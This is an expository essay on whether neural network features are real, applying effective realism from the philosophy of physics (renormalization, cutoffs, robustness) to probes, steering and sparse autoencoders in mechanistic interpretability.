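# Effective realism about neural network features: features as real within a regime

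## Features, realism and effective theories

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how trained neural networks compute their outputs by examining the numbers inside them. They usually explain a network through its features, which are internal quantities that represent properties of the input, such as the language of a text, and affect what the network does next. Researchers and philosophers disagree over whether features exist in the network or are only a convenient way to summarise it. Effective realism treats features as real within a limited range of conditions. The position comes from the philosophy of physics, where philosophers apply it to theories that are accurate within such a range and fail outside it.

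### A direction for French

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update for each list and adds it to that list. The list at a given layer and token, for a given input, is an activation. It is a vector $h$ in a space of $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is the number of entries in the list and is in the thousands for a large model.

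Researchers routinely record a model's activations while it reads text. Suppose they do this at the twelfth layer for ten thousand newspaper sentences, half of them French and half English. Single entries of an activation vector, the neurons, are often hard to interpret because the same neuron may respond to French, recipes and dates. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) calls such neurons polysemantic. Researchers therefore also look for directions. A direction is a fixed vector $v$ of length one, and the product $v \cdot h$ measures how far an activation vector $h$ points along it. If this product is high for French sentences and low for English ones, the direction tracks French.

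One way to find $v$ is to train a probe, a simple classifier that outputs "French" whenever $w \cdot h + b > 0$. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probe makes few mistakes, and $w$ is then a candidate direction. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about French, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with French in these sentences, such as accented letters.

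Steering tests whether the model uses a direction $v$. The experimenter replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. If the model then continues an English sentence in French, the direction affects the output. The size of $\alpha$ matters because a large enough value will usually ruin the output whatever the direction represents.

A feature is a direction, or a subspace spanned by several directions, that stands for a property and affects what the network does next. Barez and colleagues include both requirements in their definition. They also warn that although researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, it may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one. The same caution would apply to a direction for French. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people use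 "feature" both for something inside the model and for the property of the input that it represents. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle and the property its content. The direction $v$ is a vehicle, and being in French is its content.

A probe finds French only because someone decided to look for French. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such decision. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

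$$h \approx \sum_i z_i \phi_i, \quad \text{with most } z_i \text{ equal to zero.}$$

The directions $\phi_i$ make up the SAE's dictionary, whose size is the number of directions, typically several times $d$. In the standard version, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty $\lambda \sum_i |z_i|$, which favours using few directions at once. People or automated pipelines then label each direction by inspecting the texts on which it is most active. A small dictionary might contain one direction for French, while a larger one might have separate directions for French recipes and French legal prose. Dictionary size is thus one way to set the scale of description, meaning how finely the activations are divided into features.

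All of this is based on newspaper sentences. Text messages, sixteenth-century verse or computer code with French comments would be different inputs for the same direction, a change called distribution shift. Barez and colleagues report that steering and monitoring tools can degrade substantially under distribution shift. They also note that this can go unnoticed, because a steering vector that stops working doesn't raise an error.

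### Superposition

Superposition is the usual explanation for why directions do better than neurons. It is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly.

A two-dimensional example shows how this could work. Only two directions in a plane can be perpendicular, but three unit vectors can sit 120 degrees apart, and the dot product of any two is $-1/2$. Suppose these vectors represent French, poetry and dates, and each feature is read by taking the dot product of its vector with the activation. When only French is present, the activation is the French vector, and the three readings are $1$, $-1/2$ and $-1/2$. Treating negative readings as "absent" gives the right answer. When French and poetry are both present, each reads $1/2$ and dates reads $-1$, so the answer is still right but the signal is weaker. When all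 three are present, the vectors sum to zero and the information is lost.

So the scheme depends on sparsity, meaning that most features must be absent most of the time. It also works much better with more dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. If fifty other features are present at full strength, their stray contributions to the French reading come to roughly $\sqrt{50/4096}$, about 0.11, which is small compared with the reading of 1 that French itself produces.

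Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since many features would share each neuron, but it remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are no more features than neurons, and that dictionary methods can recover interpretable directions where there is no superposition. They also treat the assumption that features are linear directions as an approximation that holds in some settings, because probes and steering support it for many concepts but researchers have also found representations that no single direction captures.

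### Are features real?

Philosophers debated whether electrons are real long before researchers asked the same question about directions in neural networks. A scientific realist thinks that successful theories are approximately true and that the unobservable things they mention exist. An instrumentalist treats theories as tools for prediction and control, and sees no need to believe in the unobservable things they mention.

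Hilary Putnam made the best-known argument for realism. If successful theories were far from the truth, their success in predicting new observations would be a miracle, so it is more reasonable to conclude that they are close to the truth and that the entities they describe exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) twice apply this no-miracles argument to neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

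Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin by comparing a trained network to a theory. The network condenses data and then predicts data it wasn't trained on, which is roughly what a theory is for. If nothing inside the network corresponded to structure in the world, its success on new data would be an enormous coincidence. They conclude that a network that generalises contains representations and a computation over them. They call the ideal account of this computation, on a given distribution of inputs, the network's "ur-explanation".

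Next they put a researcher's explanation of the network in the place of the theory. Suppose this explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and not only the final output. Suppose too that the activations pass three tests, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from Jacqueline Harding's work on representation. For French, the tests would go like this:

- A probe can read French off the activations.
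- Removing that information makes the network worse at tasks that depend on it.
- Patching the information into the activations for an English sentence makes the network more likely to treat the sentence as French.

An explanation that did all this while describing the wrong computation would be another miracle. They conclude that "we ought to be realists about features, as variables of computation".

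The argument is weaker as a claim about networks than as a standard for explanations. A network's ability to generalise is a reason to think it has some internal structure, but not a reason to think any particular direction is real, since the structure might not be linear. The standard for explanations is much more specific, and few explanations meet it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite one that they think does, an account of how a small network performs modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of hours on a clock). They say that some others fit less well layer by layer, and concede that current statistical tests may be much too weak to settle the matter.

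Their definition of faithfulness limits the argument further. They count an explanation as faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts match the model's activations *for inputs drawn from some distribution* $D$. The argument therefore rules out a coincidence only on $D$. If $D$ consists of newspaper prose, for example, the argument supports no conclusion about text messages.

Instrumentalists can accept all these measurements and still reject the conclusion, because rival lists of features may predict equally well, in which case predictive success can't identify the true one. "Feature" here can mean a direction in the activations, the cues in a text that indicate its language (accents, the word "est"), or the property of being in French. Researchers hope to infer the property from the directions and cues. But many conflicting sets of directions and cues can describe the same network,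 and each set can be interpreted in more than one way.

A little algebra shows how easily this happens. Let $f$ be a direction for French and $g$ a direction for formal style, and let a text have $a$ units of one and $b$ of the other. Then

$$a f + b g = \tfrac{a+b}{2}(f+g) + \tfrac{a-b}{2}(f-g).$$

The left side describes the activation in terms of French and formality, and the right side in terms of "formal French" and "French rather than formal". Both reproduce every activation exactly, so reconstruction accuracy is no reason to prefer either.

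An SAE breaks the tie by selecting whichever list needs fewer directions at a time, but the researcher chose that criterion. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge, anyone who uses an SAE has already assumed that features are sparse and linear. The result also depends on the texts. If French and formality occur separately, the list with $f$ and $g$ is sparser. If the corpus consists of French legal documents and casual English chat, then $a$ and $b$ rise and fall together, and the single direction $f+g$ can represent both.

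This casts doubt on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's further claim that a network's ur-explanation is unique. The no-miracles argument does little to support that claim, since two different accounts could both be too successful to be flukes. The Alignment Forum post *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* raises the same difficulty for a common definition of features as the computational primitives of the algorithm a network implements. There may be no single clean algorithm that the network "truly" implements. Barez and colleagues leave open whether researchers should expect one correct description or accept several.

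Williams and colleagues would accept several decompositions. They object to the search for the "One True Decomposition" and cite feature splitting as an example, in which experimenters' choices affect how many features appear and how fine-grained they are. Most interpretability researchers have regarded feature splitting as a defect of SAEs, but biologists are used to mechanisms inside mechanisms. A neuron's firing is a simple event in one explanation and the product of ion channels opening and closing in another, and neither level has to be the real one. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. The neuron example is compatible with realism, even though this standard sounds instrumentalist. A neuron is still real when ion channels explain its firing, and a direction for French can likewise be real even if there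 are also directions for French recipes and French law.

### Effective theories and the position

An engineer can design a steel bridge without quantum mechanics. Atoms and electrons determine how stiff steel is, but the engineer needs only the stiffness itself, which a laboratory can measure by pulling on a bar. A simple law (stress equals stiffness times the fraction by which the steel stretches) then predicts how far the deck will sag. The law stops holding for ordinary structural steel once it has stretched by a little over 0.1%, and it is useless for a piece of metal a few atoms across. An effective theory is a theory like this one, built to hold over a limited range of scales and to leave out what happens beyond it. Its cutoff is the scale beyond which nobody should trust it. Few people would call the bridge's stiffness a fiction because a finer description exists or because the law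 fails under extreme loads.

Effective realism about features takes the same attitude to directions in a network. A feature's regime is a stated layer, distribution of inputs, scale of description and strength of intervention. **The feature is a real part of the network's computation relative to that regime if, within it, independent methods detect the feature and changing the feature changes the output as claimed.** We should believe in the feature only within that regime.

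Effective realists give up the idea that a network has one correct list of features for all purposes, but they still disagree with instrumentalists. Suppose a probe and an SAE have both found the French direction on newspaper prose, and someone invents a third method that shares none of their assumptions. An effective realist expects the new method to find the same direction on newspaper prose. An instrumentalist has no particular reason to expect this, because they consider the direction only a good summary. Neither has grounds for confidence about text messages. Any feature claim will survive if its author can narrow the regime after each failure, so effective realism has content only when the author specifies the regime before testing.

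No author seems to defend this view of features under the name "effective realism". It combines ideas from people who were working on other problems. Philosophers of physics supply the rule that one should believe an effective theory only within its range. Researchers who apply scales and cutoffs to networks borrow them from renormalization, the physicists' procedure for passing from a fine description to a coarser one. For example, *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes a small set of "effective features" that suffices to predict chosen phenomena up to a specified error. Dmitry Vaintrob said in 2025 that one can only ever interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote him with approval. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also contribute the idea of faithfulness on a distribution, and Williams and colleagues argue for several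 levels of description. Not all of these people would necessarily accept the combination. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would probably want something stronger, because they think that the ur-explanation is unique.

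## What effective realists in physics claim

The rule that one should believe an effective theory only within its range comes from a dispute about quantum field theory, which describes electrons, quarks and other particles as disturbances in fields that fill space. The predictions of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of electrons and light, agree with experiment to one part in ten billion, according to Dougherty's *Effective and selective realisms*. Physicists get these predictions by ignoring whatever happens below some very short distance, because otherwise many of their calculations give infinite answers. Since physicists discard part of the theory to get its predictions, a realist who wants to explain its success by its truth has to say which part is true.

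### Interpreting a theory that fails at short distances

Philosophers of physics have often interpreted a theory by asking what the world would be like if the theory were true in every respect. Porter Williams (2017), in *Scientific Realism Made Effective*, calls this the Standard Account. Its followers assume that the theory is true and complete at all length scales, interpret it without using any other theory, mostly ignore how physicists apply it, and look for whatever is fundamental according to it. Williams prefers to ask what our own world is approximately like, given that the theory is approximately true.

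He thinks the Standard Account is especially harmful in quantum field theory. Treating a theory as true at arbitrarily short distances requires an exact mathematical formulation that works at those distances, and nobody has constructed one for interacting fields in four spacetime dimensions. Philosophers who insist on exactness therefore study simplified theories in two or three dimensions, which lack some of the symmetries that any realistic theory needs, so they are trying to learn about our world from theories that we know don't describe it.

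The Standard Account can also lead to strange conclusions. Physicists can leave out short distances by replacing continuous spacetime with a lattice, a grid of points a fixed distance apart. Doreen Fraser argued in 2009 that anyone who takes such a theory at face value must believe that space itself is a grid. Since nobody thinks quantum field theory shows this, she concluded that theories with a cutoff are unfit for interpretation. Williams instead blames the assumption that we should believe the theory even at the scale of the grid, where physicists never trusted it.

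If we drop that assumption, the cutoff becomes useful. It appears in the equations of an effective field theory, so physicists know roughly where the equations become unreliable before they do the experiment. This helps make the phrase "approximately true", which realists have often left vague, more precise. Only the theory's claims about distances well above the cutoff are candidates for truth.

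### Robustness and mirror fermions

Even well above the cutoff, part of a theory might be there only because of how physicists imposed the cutoff. Williams separates such artefacts from the rest with a criterion from the philosopher William Wimsatt. On this criterion, we should believe in things that are robust, meaning that we can detect, measure, derive or produce them "in a variety of independent ways".

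He illustrates this with the physicist Jean Perrin's argument for molecules. In the early twentieth century, Perrin estimated Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, through several quite different experiments, and the estimates agreed. Perrin concluded that molecules were real, since otherwise there would be no reason for unrelated experiments to give the same count.

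For a field theory, the independent ways include different choices of cutoff, and physicists compare them with the renormalization group, a method for working out how a theory's equations change when one stops tracking fine detail. Suppose a theory assigns a field value to every point of a grid. A physicist groups the points into blocks two points wide, replaces the values in each block with their average, and finds the equations the averages obey. These typically contain the same interactions as before, but with different strengths. The physicist then repeats the step with blocks of blocks. Some interactions get weaker each time. If one shrinks by a factor of four each time the block width doubles, ten doublings reduce it to about a millionth of its original strength.

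In many theories all but a handful of interactions fade like this. Two theories that differ greatly at the grid spacing can then agree at long distances about everything except the values of a few constants, which physicists have to measure anyway.

Williams uses this result to answer the worry about grids. Special relativity requires all directions in space to be equivalent, but a grid looks the same only after a quarter turn. The interactions that violate this symmetry are multiplied by positive powers of $a$, so their effects at a distance $L$ shrink like $(a/L)^p$ for some positive whole number $p$. If $a$ is $10^{-35}$ metres and $L$ is $10^{-15}$ metres, about the size of a proton, then $a/L$ is $10^{-20}$. At distances where anyone can test the theory, the symmetry holds to any accuracy that could matter, even though the equations break it badly at the scale of the grid.

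His main example of an artefact involves fermions, the family of particles that includes electrons and quarks. If a physicist puts a theory of one fermion on a four-dimensional grid in the obvious way, the resulting equations describe sixteen fermions. Physicists call the fifteen extra particles mirror fermions.

The extra particles come from estimating rates of change on a grid. The simplest way to estimate how fast a field is changing at a grid point is to compare its values at the two neighbouring points. For a constant field these are equal, so the estimate is zero. But if a field alternates between $+1$ and $-1$ from each point to the next, the two neighbours of any point are also equal, so the estimate is again zero even though the field is changing as fast as the grid allows. The equations therefore treat the alternating pattern like a constant field and allow a second particle. A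 pattern may alternate or not along each of the four dimensions, which gives $2^4 = 16$ possibilities.

Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that removing the extra particles requires giving up something else. In *Exact lattice chiral symmetry*, Cherman (2024) lists desirable properties, including locality, the right behaviour at long distances and a symmetry of massless fermions. Each standard lattice method sacrifices a different combination of these.

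Under the Standard Account, a realist about the lattice theory would have to believe in sixteen kinds of fermion. Williams thinks they should believe in one. When physicists use a more careful lattice method, the theory's action (the expression from which they derive its equations of motion) separates into two parts:

$$S_{\text{lattice}} = S_{\text{continuum}} + a^p\, S_{\text{mirror}}.$$

The fermion that the physicist meant to describe is in $S_{\text{continuum}}$, which doesn't depend on the lattice spacing $a$ or the lattice method. The mirror fermions are in the other part. Their contribution changes if the physicist chooses a smaller spacing, and they appear in a different form if the physicist switches to another lattice method. Williams concludes that the mirror fermions are artefacts because they depend on choices that have nothing to do with the world, and because they play no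 essential role in the theory's successful predictions.

Robustness can also add to what a realist believes in. The force between quarks is so strong at long distances that nobody can separate two of them by more than about $10^{-15}$ metres. Beyond that distance, physicists prepare, collide and detect hadrons, which are composite particles such as protons and neutrons. Hadrons have different properties from quarks and interact differently. A philosopher who counts only fundamental things as real would leave hadrons out, and Williams argues that the theory could then no longer explain the experiments that support it. He would count both quarks and hadrons as real, each at the scale where explanations rely on them.

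### Newtonian gravity with a built-in limit

Rivat (2020), in *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations*, shows how to turn Newton's theory of gravity into an effective theory. In Newton's theory, a body at distance $r$ from a mass $M$ accelerates towards it at $GM/r^2$, where $G$ is the gravitational constant. Suppose a physicist who has never heard of general relativity suspects that this fails at short distances. They introduce an unknown length $r_0$ and add every correction in powers of $r_0/r$ that respects the symmetries of Newton's theory:

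$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{GM}{r^2}\left(1 + k_1\frac{r_0}{r} + k_2\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^2 + k_3\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^3 + \dots\right)$$

Only experiment can determine the value of each $k$. The physicist doesn't need to know what $r_0$ stands for. It turns out to be the Schwarzschild radius, the radius of a black hole of mass $M$. It equals $2GM/c^2$, where $c$ is the speed of light, and is about 3 km for the Sun.

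The table below gives the corrections for an object with the Sun's mass if every $k$ equals one. All the rows after Mercury's apply to a black hole of that mass, because the Sun is far wider than 30 km.

| Distance from the centre | First correction | Second correction | Third correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury's orbit (58 million km) | $5 \times 10^{-8}$ | $3 \times 10^{-15}$ | $1 \times 10^{-22}$ |
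| $10\,r_0$ (30 km) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| $2\,r_0$ (6 km) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| $r_0$ (3 km) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $r_0/2$ (1.5 km) | 2 | 4 | 8 |

At Mercury's distance the first correction is about 5 parts in 100 million and the rest are negligible. At 30 km a physicist would need two or three corrections for an accurate answer. At $r_0$ all the corrections matter equally, so the physicist would have to measure infinitely many values of $k$ before predicting anything. Even then, the full sum would be infinite. Closer than $r_0$, each correction is larger than the one before.

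Newton's original equation contains no such warning. It gives an infinite force only at $r = 0$, where the centres of the two bodies coincide, which no experiment can test. Constructing a length such as $r_0$ from $G$ and the masses also requires a speed, which the equation doesn't contain. Astronomers discovered that the theory was slightly wrong by observing Mercury, whose orbit rotates 43 arcseconds per century more than the theory predicts.

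Rivat would say that the original equation has extrinsic limits, which people find only by testing the theory where it fails. The effective version has intrinsic limits, because its structure indicates where it will probably fail before anyone has tested it there. He thinks this is what makes a theory effective, and he identifies four ingredients:

1. The mathematics contains a finite scale, here $r_0$, that isn't trivial in the way that $r = 0$ is.
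2. Physicists can keep adding terms that depend on this scale and respect the theory's core principles, with one unknown coefficient for each term.
3. A rule orders the terms by how much they contribute to predictions on either side of the scale. Here the rule is to count powers of $r_0/r$.
4. As physicists add terms, the predictions stay nearly the same on one side of the scale and grow without limit around it and on the other side.

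The limit has to show up in the behaviour of the equations, so a textbook remark that the theory holds only for slow-moving bodies would not be enough. To find the limit's value, physicists also need measurements from the range they can reach, and they usually assume that the coefficients are close to one. For example, if a physicist attributes Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds to the first correction and sets $k_1 = 1$, then $r_0$ comes out at about 9 km. That is three times the right answer, which is close for an estimate based on the motion of a planet tens of millions of kilometres from the Sun.

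### What an effective realist believes

Rivat finds that philosophers who defend effective realism, including Williams, James Fraser and David Wallace, have four claims in common. He calls the combination the Standard Effective Account.

The *domain restriction* claim is that an effective theory accurately represents something only if the theory can specify that thing's core properties within the range where its predictions are likely to be accurate. Massive bodies that orbit slowly and far apart meet this condition, but a field with a value at every point of space does not, because its core properties include values at points much closer together than the cutoff.

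According to the *new physics* claim, the theory's failure at the cutoff suggests that it leaves something out or describes something wrongly. The effective theory of gravity, for example, allows two small, dense bodies to come closer than $r_0$, but gives a useless answer when they do. The theory is therefore probably missing something, and the failure is not just a sign that there are no shorter distances to describe.

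The *approximate truth* claim is the realist part. Within its range, the theory describes things approximately as they are, including things nobody can observe. Rivat's example is a black hole, which a Newtonian can describe quite well as a massive body as long as other bodies stay far away and move slowly.

Finally, the *stability* claim is that these descriptions will probably stay approximately accurate when a better theory comes along. Rivat argues that if a new theory gives slightly better predictions at large distances, a physicist can match them by adjusting the old theory's correction terms, which become negligible as $r$ grows, whatever the new theory is about. At most, the new theory changes the constants in the leading terms.

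### Theories that nobody has considered

Effective realists offer the stability claim as an answer to an old argument against realism, the pessimistic meta-induction. Scientists have often accepted successful theories that turned out to be false, such as the theory that light is a vibration of an invisible ether, so we should expect today's theories to turn out false too. Effective realists reply that the renormalization group shows which parts of today's theories will survive any later discovery about short distances.

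Laura Ruetsche (2018), in *Renormalization Group Realism*, argues that this only makes the sceptical possibilities "retreat a level". Physicists use the renormalization group to compare theories within a space of possible theories. They might find that every theory in the space leads to the same physics at long distances, but they defined the space using assumptions from their current framework. If the true successor lies outside it, we learn little from agreement among the theories inside. Ruetsche's later paper, *A Problem of Scale*, questions a related success of the method, which is explaining why our best theories are renormalizable (roughly, why a finite number of measured constants is enough to get predictions from them). She thinks one element of this explanation may be too weak for the role physicists give it.

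Rivat's argument from correction terms is a partial answer, since physicists can use these terms to represent the long-distance effects of many kinds of new physics without knowing which kind is real. Effective realists can add that independent evidence supports the assumptions that define the space, such as quantum mechanics and special relativity. But the stability claim is then only as secure as this evidence. Rivat accepts that a future theory could contradict an effective theory's account of what exists, even in the range where their predictions agree.

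Gravity may already be an example. General relativity agrees very closely with Newton's theory about planets, but it does not treat gravity as a force. Juha Saatsi has used this case against Matthias Egg, another effective realist, who characterises the things in an effective theory by what they do. Forces have a large role in Newton's theory, so Egg should apparently believe in them. If he also believes general relativity, his beliefs about gravity contradict each other.

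Ladyman and Lorenzetti, in *Effective Ontic Structural Realism*, respond by making existence relative to scale. In their view, to exist is to be a real pattern. A pattern is real if it supports predictions and captures information about the world more efficiently than a complete list of the details would, and if we would lose track of something without it. Newtonian forces could be real at the scale of planets without being part of what general relativity describes at other scales. This removes the contradiction but weakens the realists' claim. They can say that the pattern in the planets' motions was real, but perhaps not that Newton was right about what produces it.

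### What is left to believe in?

Even if the renormalization group protects something, effective realists still need to say what it is. They want something they can describe within the theory's range, that doesn't depend on arbitrary choices, and that is definite enough to explain the theory's success. Rivat examines four candidates from quantum field theory and thinks each falls short.

James Fraser proposed in 2018 that realists should commit to long-distance correlations, which measure how strongly the field at one place varies with the field at another place far away. These correlations are closely tied to the theory's successful predictions. But Rivat, following Ruetsche, points out that an opponent of realism can accept them too, as a summary of what measurements would show. The correlations' values also include extra factors that depend on how the physicist averages over fine detail,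 so they aren't strictly independent of method.

Particles, such as Williams's hadrons, seem easier for a realist to believe in, but the renormalization group's averaging mixes the states of different kinds of particle. Only particles that travel freely, long before or after a collision, avoid this mixing. Quarks never travel freely, so a realist who commits only to free particles would have to give up quarks and would have little to say about interactions.

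A field on a lattice has no properties below the grid spacing, so it stays within the theory's range. But many grids with different spacings and arrangements give the same predictions at long distances, and a realist has no reason to believe in one rather than another. Rivat (2025), in *Still no peace on the lattice*, adds that realistic lattice theories differ too much from the corresponding continuum theories, even at low energies, to stand in for them. This is also a problem for generalising from Williams's lattice examples.

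A continuous field avoids the choice of grid, but it has a value at every point, so it violates the domain restriction claim. Rivat argues that we can't rescue it by calling it approximately accurate. Compared with a lattice field, it commits us to infinitely many additional claims about short distances, all of which we have good reason to distrust.

Rivat suggests avoiding this problem by changing what it means for such a claim to be true. On this proposal, the statement "the field has a value at every point" is true or false only relative to a range of scales, whereas realists have traditionally held that it is simply true or false, or at least approximately so. We already seem to talk about water this way. Water is a continuous fluid if we're discussing waves in a harbour, but not if we're discussing molecules. Similarly, a physicist who describes a continuous field is making a claim about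 the structure of matter at long distances.

This would let realists keep the continuous field that most physicists work with. The proposal is still about matter and not just measurements, so it isn't a form of instrumentalism. But Rivat only sketches it, and anyone who adopts it gives up part of what realists have usually meant by truth. They would also need to explain which statements hold relative to long distances and which don't, since a lattice theorist could try to defend the grid in the same way.

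### Conservative and radical versions

Dougherty thinks effective realists also disagree about how to interpret a theory's mathematics. He distinguishes two positions, which he admits are caricatures. A conservative effective realist first reads the mathematics literally, as a description of some possible world, and then uses the cutoff to decide which parts of the description to believe. A radical effective realist uses the cutoff earlier, to help decide what the mathematics describes.

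Conservative and radical effective realists disagree about mirror fermions. A conservative has to accept that the lattice theory describes sixteen kinds of fermion. They can withhold belief from properties that depend on the lattice spacing, but the number of kinds doesn't. Ruetsche raised this as an objection to effective realism in 2020. A radical can reply that the theory describes only one kind, because physicists never use the other fifteen to represent anything. Dougherty reads Williams as a radical, although Williams presents his view as a form of selective realism, the more traditional strategy of believing only some parts of a successful theory.

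If a physicist removes the infinities in quantum electrodynamics by discarding everything above a cutoff energy, the probabilities of an experiment's possible outcomes no longer add up to 100%. This happens at all energies, and the size of the error depends on the cutoff. Other methods avoid the problem, such as treating the number of spacetime dimensions as a variable during the calculation. So the claim that low-energy physics is the same for every choice of method is false for this theory. Everyone agrees that the naive cutoff is a bad method, but effective realists need a reason to exclude it besides its disagreement with the other methods. Otherwise they could count anything as robust by excluding the methods that fail to find it.

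Both the conservative and the radical can give such a reason. In quantum electrodynamics, many mathematical expressions, called potentials, represent the same physical state. A naive cutoff may keep one of these potentials and discard another, which makes no sense if they represent the same thing. The conservative can reject the cutoff for this reason, but then needs a new version of the theory in which each state has only one description, and nobody has produced one. The radical keeps the existing mathematics and specifies which potentials are equivalent at each energy scale. A cutoff that respects these equivalences gives sensible probabilities within the theory's range.

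Dougherty favours the radical version because it allows realism about quantum electrodynamics now. He concedes that it needs a lot of development, since radicals interpret the mathematics case by case and it isn't obvious that they will always reach a single answer.

### Butterfield's assessment

Jeremy Butterfield, a philosopher of physics at Cambridge, gave a more deflationary assessment in *Renormalisation and Realism*, a talk in Vienna in June 2026 (Butterfield 2026). He praises effective field theories and thinks they are fully compatible with scientific realism. He agrees that the idea has to amount to more than the platitude that our theories are fallible and limited in scope, and he credits the renormalization group with letting physicists calculate where a theory might break down. But he calls Williams's Standard Account a straw man and says the merits of the alternative are "old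 news" for realism.

Butterfield's reason is that a sensible realist never needed a theory to be true at every scale. We can be sure that insulin is made of amino acids, for example, without having any view about what is fundamental. Scientists have usually distinguished what they had firmly established from what they were guessing, and Butterfield agrees with Wayne Myrvold that very little of what they considered firmly established has since been overturned. If so, the pessimistic meta-induction was never much of a threat to realism.

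The charge of attacking a straw man seems only partly fair. Williams himself says that no particular philosopher holds every part of the Standard Account, and that its followers know their theories fail at short distances. But he also quotes several philosophers who define interpretation as saying what the world would be like if a theory were true, and Doreen Fraser's argument about grids does seem to rely on that definition. Butterfield makes a stronger point when he says that effective realism doesn't settle whether quantum field theory is ultimately about fields or particles, and doesn't solve the measurement problem, the question of how definite experimental outcomes arise from quantum states that seem to allow several.

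Williams takes the extra particles in the theorem about mirror fermions as a reason to ignore the lattice. Butterfield suggests that they could instead be evidence against there being a lattice, since we don't observe the fifteen partners that a real one would produce. He thinks a realist should infer that spacetime is continuous if the theorem's conditions were met and the theory were wholly confirmed and free of conflict with any other. This also requires that no conflict would appear at scales too small for us to probe. Butterfield acknowledges that this last condition is harder to establish, and an effective realist would say that we have no grounds for assuming it.

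## Whether a neural network supplies what an effective theory needs

Physicists can often tell where an effective theory will fail before they test it there, because its equations contain a scale around which the corrections stop shrinking. If descriptions of networks in terms of features contained such a scale, researchers would know in advance which inputs to distrust. Without one, effective realists about features can still limit their belief to the range where a description works, but they lack the physicists' way of finding where that range ends.

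One test is whether a description has Rivat's four ingredients: a finite scale, further terms that depend on it, a rule for ordering those terms, and predictions that stay stable on one side of the scale. For features, the description is an SAE's account of an activation as a sum of a few directions from its dictionary.

In *Scientific Theory and Possibility*, Baron, Le Bihan and Read use "effective" more loosely than Rivat does. They define an effective law as a regularity that holds in one specified domain and breaks down in another. Any conditions can specify a domain, not only a range of energies, and they think biology probably has such laws too. "Activations at layer twelve point along $v$ when the text is French" could be one, if it holds for newspaper prose and fails for comments in computer code. But Newton's original theory of gravity meets this definition and not Rivat's, and the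 same could be true of a feature claim.

### Two kinds of cutoff

Rivat's first ingredient is a finite scale. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, by Lauren Greenspan and eleven colleagues, describes two kinds of cutoff that a network might have.

Training creates an implicit cutoff. A network has a limited size and sees limited data, so it learns to resolve structure in the data only down to some level. A small model might represent French without representing any difference between Belgian and Parisian French, so it would have no finer features for those dialects. Greenspan and colleagues conjecture that networks organise features into a hierarchy that ends at such a level. As evidence, they mention directions along which activations barely vary, and gaps in the eigenvalues of kernels, functions that measure how similarly the network treats two inputs.

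An explicit cutoff is set by the analyst's tool, for example through an SAE's dictionary size, its sparsity penalty, or the share of the variance the analyst keeps. Training an SAE with 4,000 directions instead of 64,000 makes this cutoff coarser without changing the network. Greenspan and colleagues say that a good explicit cutoff should be no finer than the implicit one. A dictionary that divides French more finely than the network does will contain artefacts.

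Neither kind of cutoff yet provides what Rivat asks for. An explicit cutoff is easy to state, but one can't tell from the number 64,000 that the French direction will fail on text messages. An implicit cutoff would be more informative, since it belongs to the network, but nobody has a general method for finding it. Greenspan and colleagues expect the search to be largely empirical. They suspect that a single natural scale, if there is one, will combine several quantities researchers can already track, such as the granularity of the text and the depth of the layer.

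*Fruit of Preterition*, a post on a personal blog, proposes a way to find a natural scale. It starts from the empirical neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly training on one input would change the network's output on another. The post rescales these values into the probabilities of a random walk from input to input. A walk that enters a group of strongly linked inputs rarely leaves it. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the walk corresponds to a pattern of movement that takes about $-1/\ln\lambda$ steps to die away.

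Suppose the largest eigenvalues are 1, 0.99, 0.98, 0.5 and 0.45. The first represents the walk's permanent average behaviour. The second and third correspond to patterns that last about 99 and 49 steps, and the fourth to a pattern that lasts about 1.4 steps. The gap after the third eigenvalue suggests that the inputs form three groups, and that describing them by group would lose only the fast movement inside each. If the eigenvalues instead fell smoothly from 1 to 0.45, there would be no clear number of groups, which the post treats as a sign that the coarse description is untrustworthy.

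A missing gap would be the right sort of warning, because it would come from the mathematics and not from a failed prediction. But the researcher chooses the kernel's inputs, so a clean gap for newspaper prose would not guarantee one for text messages. The post also suggests that the links between a network's weights may look tangled because they average over very different inputs. It proposes grouping the inputs and recomputing the links within each group. If the links became much cleaner, this would be good evidence that networks have regimes; otherwise, the tangle would be part of the network itself.

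### The missing regulator

The post *Renormalization Redux* recommends applying field theory to interpretability, but a field theorist objected in the comments that it names no regulator. A regulator is a device, such as a cutoff energy, that physicists use to remove infinities from a calculation. The answer then depends on the cutoff, and they remove this dependence by adjusting constants such as masses and charges, which they have to measure anyway. The commenter asked what plays this role in interpretability and what would justify it. The post discusses the ratios 1/width and depth/width, but these might only serve to order the terms in an expansion, which the commenter called "a different thing entirely".

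According to one reply in the thread, the coarse-graining step can serve as the regulator in a discrete system, and there is a lot of freedom in choosing that step. According to a second reply, depth/width is one cutoff and the data supply another, but more work is needed to understand how the two fit together.

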